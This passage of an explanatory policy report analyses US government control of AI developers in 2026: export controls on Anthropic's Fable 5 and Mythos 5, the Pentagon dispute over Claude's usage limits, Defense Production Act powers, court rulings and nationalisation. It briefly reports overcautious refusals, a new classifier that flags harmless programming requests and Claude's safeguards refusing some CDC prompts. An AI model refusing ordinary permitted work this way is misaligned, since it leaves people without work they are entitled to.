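Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to the Financial Times, as cited by Engadget. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, which it described as partly a continuation of earlier work:

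- It will give government evaluators expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will assign research teams to joint work on AI security and provide computing capacity for government testing.
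- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Working closely with the government, Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so paying customers got back a somewhat more restrictive service. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

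### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check whether they need a licence. It can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular export immediately and without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

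Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited two provisions. One, section 744.22 of the regulations, authorises an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The version posted by BIS defines this use narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing military equipment in support of a military intelligence service. It also includes a presumption that officials will refuse a licence, so applying for one would probably not have helped Anthropic restore access.

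This provision supports the order's form better than its reach. The regulation names specific countries, but Lutnick's letter applied to foreigners everywhere, so a software developer in Canada needed the same permission as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown finds some public factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported offensive capabilities, but knows of no precedent for using that concern to impose a worldwide licence requirement.

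The other provision is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which comes from the 2018 Act and covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Its wording helps the government most, because it expressly allows interim controls imposed "by informing a person that a license is required for export". But those controls apply to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what allowed the department to bypass it.

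The government could answer that interim controls exist for threats too urgent to wait for public comment. That is a sensible purpose, but the sentence refers to technology "identified pursuant to" the slower process and makes no separate exception for emergencies. When setting the level of control, the secretary must also consider which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology, a duty that is hard to reconcile with a uniform worldwide rule.

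It is also uncertain whether a model counts as "technology". The 2018 Act defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not say which item Fable 5 was necessary for. The Biden administration had tried to settle part of this question in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which put certain model weights on the control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which had been the clearest basis for controlling a model.

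### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer who shows restricted designs to a German colleague in Texas may therefore need a licence for Germany. The order could cover ordinary users in the United States only if giving them access to Fable 5 counted as a release of technology.

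Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control, which are the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best because they are technical information that someone can copy and use. But users never receive the weights, so controlling them alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not its customers. Rozenshtein adds that such a control might have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

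Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access is probably not a release. A user sends text to a server and gets text back, without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access does not count because it does not reveal the technology.

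The essay supports this with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source from object code. Even so, the deemed export rule covers only source code. If giving a foreigner in the United States a complete program in object code is not a deemed export, it is hard to see why letting the same person query a program on a remote server would be.

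BIS has taken a similar position on cloud services. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website in June 2026, it said that remote use of software is not an export unless the user also receives technology or source code. Mayer Brown reads the Remote Access Security Act, the bill to extend export controls to remote use, as a sign that legislators thought BIS did not yet have this power.

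Another objection in the Harvard essay, that the regulations exempt software a company has already distributed widely, seems weaker. Fable 5 was available to the public, but Anthropic sold access to the model without distributing it. If users never receive the model, as the main objection assumes, Anthropic can hardly claim to have published it.

### The best case for the government

Commerce's best argument that access transfers technology is distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting Claude's capabilities this way. On this view, each answer reveals very little, but millions of answers can give a competitor much of what the weights would have provided. The Harvard essay argues in response that when the item is object code, the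 rules do not treat the possibility of laborious extraction as a release. Commerce could answer that distillation is already happening on a large scale, but this would support limits on bulk use better than a ban on all use by foreigners.

Rozenshtein offers a theory based on the models' answers. If a foreign user obtains working attack code, that code may be information necessary for using a controlled cyber weapon, and the user has plainly received it. This avoids the dispute over what counts as a release. But most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To ban all access on this ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The legal case would then depend on the same facts that Sacks and Anthropic disputed. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not mention any type of answer.

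The need to act quickly also supports the government's case. If Fable 5 really had allowed anyone to build a serious cyber weapon, a months-long public consultation would have been useless. Congress authorised "is informed" letters so that officials could act before the damage was done. Courts also often defer to the government on national security, but even if they accepted its judgment of the danger, they would still have to decide what "export" means.

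Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", meaning that it could work if the facts support it. The Harvard essay calls the legal basis novel and uncertain. The objections are stronger on the central point, because BIS's own guidance does not treat remote use as an export. Commerce could have defended a narrower order more easily, such as one limited to the weights or to users in the countries named in section 744.22. Such an order would probably not have forced Anthropic to shut down either model.

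### Why emergency economic powers fit no better

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president regulate many transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury Department uses it to impose sanctions, which, unlike the export regulations, sometimes cover services directly. Sanctions against Russia already apply to certain cloud services. If the government acted under IEEPA, it might therefore not have to prove that answering a prompt is an export.

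An order under IEEPA would face other difficulties, as the Harvard essay explains. The Berman Amendment prevents the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. A model's answers, and perhaps the model itself, arguably fall into the same category. An existing emergency declaration, Executive Order 13873, concerns foreign adversaries that exploit American information technology, but it was written to deal with imports, and Fable 5 is an American service sold abroad. A new declaration might fix that mismatch, but it could not remove the limit Congress set in the Berman Amendment. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

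Section 4817, which Lutnick cited as one of the order's two legal grounds, does not let Commerce control technology described in the part of IEEPA that contains the Berman Amendment. An argument about informational materials could therefore have weakened that ground. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the amendment as a limit that the export regulations lack, which is not entirely right for this order.

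### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and it said that it had overnight lost access to the model at the centre of its development work. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* quotes the complaint as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, and asked the court to set it aside. It also planned to seek an emergency ruling to block enforcement of the order while the case continued.

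Anthropic was not a party. It was already fighting the administration in court over the Pentagon dispute, but its only comment on the export order was to thank the administration for working to resolve the matter.

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the order ended. The case therefore produced no decision on whether access to a model is an export. A short order is difficult to challenge because it can do its damage in days, courts usually need longer to reach a judgment, and the government can end the dispute by withdrawing the order.

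Commerce kept its claim to this power. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected the government to develop more rules for releasing advanced models, and that the June executive order was the framework for now. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

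### The request to OpenAI

When Legion sued, its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, "like OpenAI". Three days later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it had shown the government what the model could do before launch and was limiting the release at the government's request. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a short-term step and the best way to make the model widely available in the coming weeks.

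OpenAI described a request and did not mention a licence requirement. It may have had its own reasons to agree, since a cautious launch reduces the risk of misuse and of a later recall. But it decided while Fable 5 was still offline, so it knew what a formal order could do to a competitor. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order. This makes it harder for companies to refuse to take part, even though the process is formally voluntary.

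The GPT-5.6 release also affected customers differently. Nobody had yet built a product on the model, so the limits only delayed access. Legion, by contrast, said it had lost a model it was already using to build its product.

### Which powers the government used

On paper, the June 2026 order used the power to direct, because it decided who could use the models, but in effect it stopped both models. The government then used the power to direct more openly on 26 June, when it approved a list of organisations for Mythos 5. It also influenced how Fable 5 behaved. The original letter did not tell Anthropic to change anything, but Anthropic trained a stricter classifier while negotiating the model's return. None of the published terms gave the government a copy of the weights.

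The government did all this through coercion, without seizing any machines. Anthropic's services and the clouds that resold the models belonged to a few American companies, all of which could face penalties under US law. Every answer also required a new computation on machines that these companies controlled, so when they stopped accepting requests, customers could no longer use the models and kept only the answers they already had.

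Export controls would have been far less effective against an open-weight model. Reddie notes that such models have so far escaped licensing because nobody can stop them spreading once they are published. Fable 5 was available for three days before the order. If Anthropic had published its weights on 9 June, people around the world could have downloaded them before Lutnick's letter arrived, and closing Anthropic's accounts would not have affected their copies.

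## Can a government force a developer to supply a model on its terms?

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried and failed to make Anthropic supply Claude without two limits in the company's terms. It threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic refused, and the government never issued an order under the act. Instead it declared the company a supply-chain risk. One federal court has struck down that designation, while another has upheld a parallel one under a different law.

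### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the history, most of which is undisputed. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the department and Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

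Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one. For example, it allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The department and outside cloud providers tested each new version, and the department decided when to install it. Anthropic therefore had much less control over Claude in the military's systems than in its own public service. It could shape a model's behaviour only before delivery and could direct the military's use of it only through the contract.

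The commercial version of Claude has stricter safeguards, which led it to refuse some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic had to work with the government and its own partners to fix the problem.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began to discuss putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every usage limit and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

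Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on Friday the 27th to accept the department's terms. He said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reported that Claude was then the only model running on the military's classified systems, and quoted a defence official as saying "the problem for these guys is they are that good".

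Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei described the agreement's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". His judgment is weak evidence of what the agreement contained, because OpenAI was a rival and he had lost his own deal that day.

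Claude stayed in military use after the ban. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, and a memo of 5 March gave the department's offices 180 days to remove it. Negotiations also continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports cited by the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

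### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act's main powers of compulsion are in its first title. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains how they might apply to an AI developer. The priority power lets the president require a company to fill a government order before anyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.

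The president can also require any company he considers capable of the work to accept a contract it does not want. Finally, he can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government rationed copper and aluminium during the Korean War, but it has barely used the allocation power since, according to James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites.

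The Biden administration had already applied the DPA to AI. Its 2023 executive order required developers to report on their training runs and safety tests, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that the act does not reach AI at all. But the order is a poor precedent for forcing a company to supply anything, because it relied on a separate title of the act that covers information-gathering.

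Trump later used the act less coercively. In June 2026 he invoked it to increase munitions production, under a section that allows voluntary agreements between companies and the government, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported.

Congress had last extended the act through September 2026, and it is unclear whether it has since renewed or changed the act's powers of compulsion. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration was still directing DPA money to energy projects in late October. This spending does not show that the powers were renewed, because a government may be able to spend money already set aside after its power to issue new orders has lapsed. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes a group of expiring laws that Congress had to deal with by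 11 December, when temporary government funding also ran out.

### What the Pentagon could demand

A demand for earlier service is the easiest to defend. If Anthropic were short of computing capacity, the Pentagon could order it to serve military users before commercial customers. The military would get the same Claude on the same terms. The priority power clearly covers such an order, and the two sides were not arguing about it.

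The Pentagon seems to have mainly wanted the same model without the usage limits. Its best argument is that removing the limits would not change the product, since the weights and capabilities would stay the same. The president can also allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, but the department can direct otherwise.

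Anthropic could argue that the limits are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them. The act does not clearly authorize the government to demand a product a company doesn't make. By default, Commerce's rules also let companies refuse orders for items they don't supply. Courts are often reluctant to find sweeping powers in ambiguous laws, as the Supreme Court was when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

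Rozenshtein considers both positions arguable but thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government. Evidence from the later lawsuit supports him. Anthropic showed that it could not technically enforce the limits on the military's copies of Claude. This helped it answer the charge that it might sabotage those copies, but it also means that Anthropic could have dropped the limits without changing the model. Anthropic's best reply is that it based the limits on its own testing, so they describe what Claude can do safely and are more than a commercial preference.

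Retraining the model would be the most severe demand. A senior defence official told Axios that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. A model with different behaviour looks much more like a new product than the same model under a different contract does. The government could point out that the act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, also believe they can make companies accept contracts for products the companies do not ordinarily make. Baker replies that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly.

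The closest precedent is from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make Apple help it unlock iPhones, in some cases by writing custom software. In one case a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure, whereas the Defense Production Act (DPA) expressly allows compulsion. That difference makes the precedent less useful to Anthropic, although it suggests that judges may hesitate to make a company build something that defeats the purpose of its product.

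Anthropic could also claim a right to free speech. If its training choices are like an editor's choices, an order to remove safeguards would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this extends. The government could answer that a model on a classified network is a tool, and that no officer reading its output would take it for Anthropic's opinion. The free-speech claim would be weaker against an order that only removed contract terms, because Claude's answers would stay the same.

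A developer that ignored a DPA order would risk criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects it to comply under protest instead and ask a court to suspend the order, which can take only a few days. An order to retrain a model would still be difficult to enforce, because a judge can easily tell whether a company has delivered a model but not whether its engineers did their best work on it.

### What a designation does to other customers

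The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power but defines risk more broadly. Neither law bars ordinary businesses from buying from the designated company.

Hegseth's announcement on 27 February went much further, banning military contractors from commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude and also sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, the ban would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and could have left Anthropic without enough machines to run its models. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban, but did not withdraw it. At a hearing in March, the government's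 lawyer would not agree to an injunction against the ban.

Customers reacted before anyone had clarified the scope. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026.

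These were the company's own projections. The appeals court in Washington was sceptical of the claimed harm to Anthropic's reputation, noting that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. But growth elsewhere could have outweighed any damage from the designation.

Even the narrower version is hard for contractors to apply. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the procurement rule bars use "as part of the performance of the contract". A contractor may not know whether this covers an accounting program that runs on Claude, or a tool its staff use for both military and civilian work. Some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products altogether to avoid the question.

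### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. The California case also covered Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in northern California | Blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while the case continues |
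| 8 April | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
| 27 August | Federal district court in northern California | Rules for Anthropic on most claims and sets aside the section 3252 designation |
| 25 September | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one |

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

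In August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic had openly argued over contract terms, and the government had no evidence that it would tamper with Claude. The Pentagon had also failed to tell Congress which milder measures it had considered, as the law requires. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

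The 2018 act refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit's majority, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. On the majority's reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, even if it means well. The test depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

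Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, because it follows words such as "sabotage" in the act. Otherwise, she argued, the government could designate any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing a lawful restriction the government disliked. Under the majority's reading, according to National Law Review, even a software company that can cut off customers for not paying could count as a risk. Almost every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the ruling could also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

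The courts differed more directly on why the government had acted. The D.C. Circuit attributed its actions to the contract dispute and found no causal link to Anthropic's public advocacy. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, since he demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term, not that it stop speaking. Judge Lin relied on attacks in the announcements of 27 February on the company's "arrogance" and ideology, and on complaints in the designation papers about its conduct in the press. The contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why contractors had to end unrelated business with Anthropic or why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

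On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

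The full court had not announced a decision by late November. Unless the court overturns the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can prohibit contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### The case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's argument applies even if Anthropic's intentions are good. Voters choose the president, who commands the military within limits set by Congress and the courts. If suppliers could add their own prohibitions, unelected executives would have a say in how the country fights. Commanders would have to keep track of each contractor's terms as well as the law.

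Such terms could matter during an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The Pentagon also claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude, about the model's use in the raid on Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied this.

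Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to this uncertainty. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), is a think tank allied with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over its lawful military uses.

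Anthropic answers that it leaves military decisions to the department and has never objected to a particular operation. The limits had been in force for about two years without the department treating them as a security risk. A promise to stay within the law may do little to settle the dispute, because Congress has set few substantive rules for military AI. Rozenshtein thinks the dispute would never have started if Congress had set such rules.

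The government's case is a good reason to buy from another company, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help with the switch. That case would justify compulsion only if no other company could do the work. In February that was close to true on classified systems, but xAI had already signed a contract to supply them, and the department was negotiating with OpenAI and Google.

### Did the threats work?

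Rozenshtein wrote the day after the ultimatum that Hegseth only had to make the threat credible enough to change behaviour, and did not have to win in court. Anthropic's response is evidence against this. The company had given up most of its limits during ordinary negotiations, but it kept the last two despite both threats and the loss of its Pentagon business.

Anthropic's competitors were more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, but it is unclear whether the threats were the reason. Before the ultimatum, xAI had already accepted the terms for classified work, and other developers had reportedly accepted them for unclassified work, because they wanted the contracts. OpenAI reached its agreement after seeing what happened to Anthropic, but it also had a chance to replace a rival, so its decision does not show whether fear or commercial interest mattered more.

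The effect on third parties was clearer. Some federal agencies cut off Claude on the day of Trump's announcement. Law firms advised clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and many defence contractors were looking for ways to stop using its models. All this happened before the first court ruling on 26 March, and was partly a response to a contractor ban that had no basis in statute. Contractors had little reason to wait for a judge, because replacing an AI model usually costs far less than losing the military's business.

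## Could a state take over an AI developer outright?

A US president probably could not take over an AI developer without authority from Congress, and the government would have to pay for what it took. China's government faces fewer legal obstacles but has so far preferred to direct its developers while leaving them in private hands. Either state could seize files and machines much more easily than it could keep the researchers who build new models.

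### Steps between regulation and ownership

Nationalisation normally means a state takes ownership of a company or industry. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 analysis by the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that the US government is more likely to gain control of AI developers gradually, adding measures as its security concerns grow.

Placing officials inside a company is one of the milder measures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, where they watch operations closely but do not run them. The US government went much further in 2008, when a federal regulator took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two failing mortgage companies. The regulator replaced their chief executives and ran both companies without buying out the shareholders.

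When officials must approve releases, they have a say over each product, as the Food and Drug Administration does when it decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. The executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary preview of new AI models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the result as "state access without formal state control". It predicts that conditions on releases and training runs will come next, followed by classified development and government priority over chips and power.

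Under an exclusive contract, a private company does certain work only for the state. During the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, the chemical company DuPont supplied the engineers and ran the government's plutonium plant at Hanford, which it also built, for its costs and a fee of one dollar. An AI developer could build military models on similar terms.

Full nationalisation of an AI developer has so far only been proposed. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company. According to the Cairo Review, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The magazine interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning.

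### OpenAI's offer of a stake

A government shareholding has come closer to happening. On 5 June 2026 President Trump said that the United States might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5 per cent of its shares. The government would pay no cash and would hold the shares through a new public wealth fund. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026).

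Hof (2026), in *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail*, thought the deal unlikely and noted that some critics called it a bribe because the same administration regulates OpenAI. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* cites a Reuters source as saying that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership. When TIME asked Trump that autumn about stakes in the two companies, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the same interview he flatly rejected nationalising the leading developers, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

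The rights attached to a share can matter more than the size of the stake. In 2025 the U.S. government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of Intel, the chipmaker, and received no seat on its board. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, it has a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions. The administration has used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*.

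A golden share in OpenAI with a veto over releases would let the government stop a model. A five per cent stake without special rights would bring income but little say over what the company builds. It could also make the government a more lenient regulator, because delaying a profitable model would reduce the value of its investment.

### What US law allows

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that the war effort needed steel and that his constitutional powers allowed the seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants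 in labour disputes.

Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. A president's power to seize OpenAI by executive order would probably be close to its weakest. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

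A narrower law, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military supplies. It covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. A general-purpose AI service does not fit that description well. A model built only for the military would fit better, but the government would still have to persuade a court that software counts as an "article".

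The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally the market value, for property it takes, even temporarily. After the government seized coal mines in 1943, the Supreme Court made it cover losses that one mining company had suffered under government control (*United States v. Pewee Coal*, 1951). The court has held that trade secrets can be property, so a developer could probably claim payment for secret model weights. At its March 2026 valuation, OpenAI alone would cost nearly as much as the United States spends on its military in a year.

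The government may also have to compensate a developer for regulation that is severe enough. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* applies the Supreme Court's *Penn Central* test, under which courts consider the economic harm, the investors' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Forcing a developer to share its models with competitors might require compensation. The government would argue that anyone who invests in technology with obvious military uses should expect regulation.

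### Wartime powers over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities, or authorize a federal agency to use and control them, once he has proclaimed a state or threat of war. Truman had no such power over the steel mills. The president can also do this to radio stations after proclaiming another kind of national emergency. The government must compensate the owners. If they reject the president's figure, it pays them 75 per cent of that amount and they can sue for more.

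It is unclear whether an AI data centre counts as a wire communication facility. The act's definition includes equipment and services "incidental to" transmission, and a data centre sends its answers to users over cables. But its main work is computing those answers, and Congress wrote the law for telephones and telegraphs. The section applies more clearly to the cables. A president would therefore take less legal risk using this law to cut a model off from its users than using it to run the model.

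The US government took over the national telephone and telegraph networks in August 1918, under a resolution of Congress. It left the managers in place, paid the companies and returned the networks a year later. A similar arrangement would suit an AI developer better than replacing its management, since few officials know how to run one.

### How the Chinese state directs its developers

Chinese law gives officials several ways to control an AI company without owning it. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop the output, correct the model (for example, by retraining it) and report to the authorities. Officials can demand information about the training data and suspend the service. The measures exempt models that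 a company does not offer to the public.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and lets agencies ask them for help. Its wording is broad enough for an agency to request a copy of a model's weights, though it does not mention them. In a war, the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets governments requisition civilian equipment and facilities, with compensation for losses. The constitution also allows the state to take private property in the public interest if it pays compensation.

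The Chinese state has also used less formal methods. In 2021 a government-backed fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it one of three board seats. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips that officials had encouraged it to use. If the report is correct, the chips' poor performance limited the government's influence over DeepSeek's choice of hardware.

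The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little need to nationalise companies it can already direct. Chinese developers depend on private investment, commercial customers and ambitious engineers, and a takeover could drive all of them away. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 reaffirmed the state's support for private companies. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would consider formal seizure only in unusual circumstances, such as a war over Taiwan or a vital developer resisting instructions. Even then, Beijing would probably first try tighter licensing, control over computing capacity and mandatory government access.

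### What a seizing state would need

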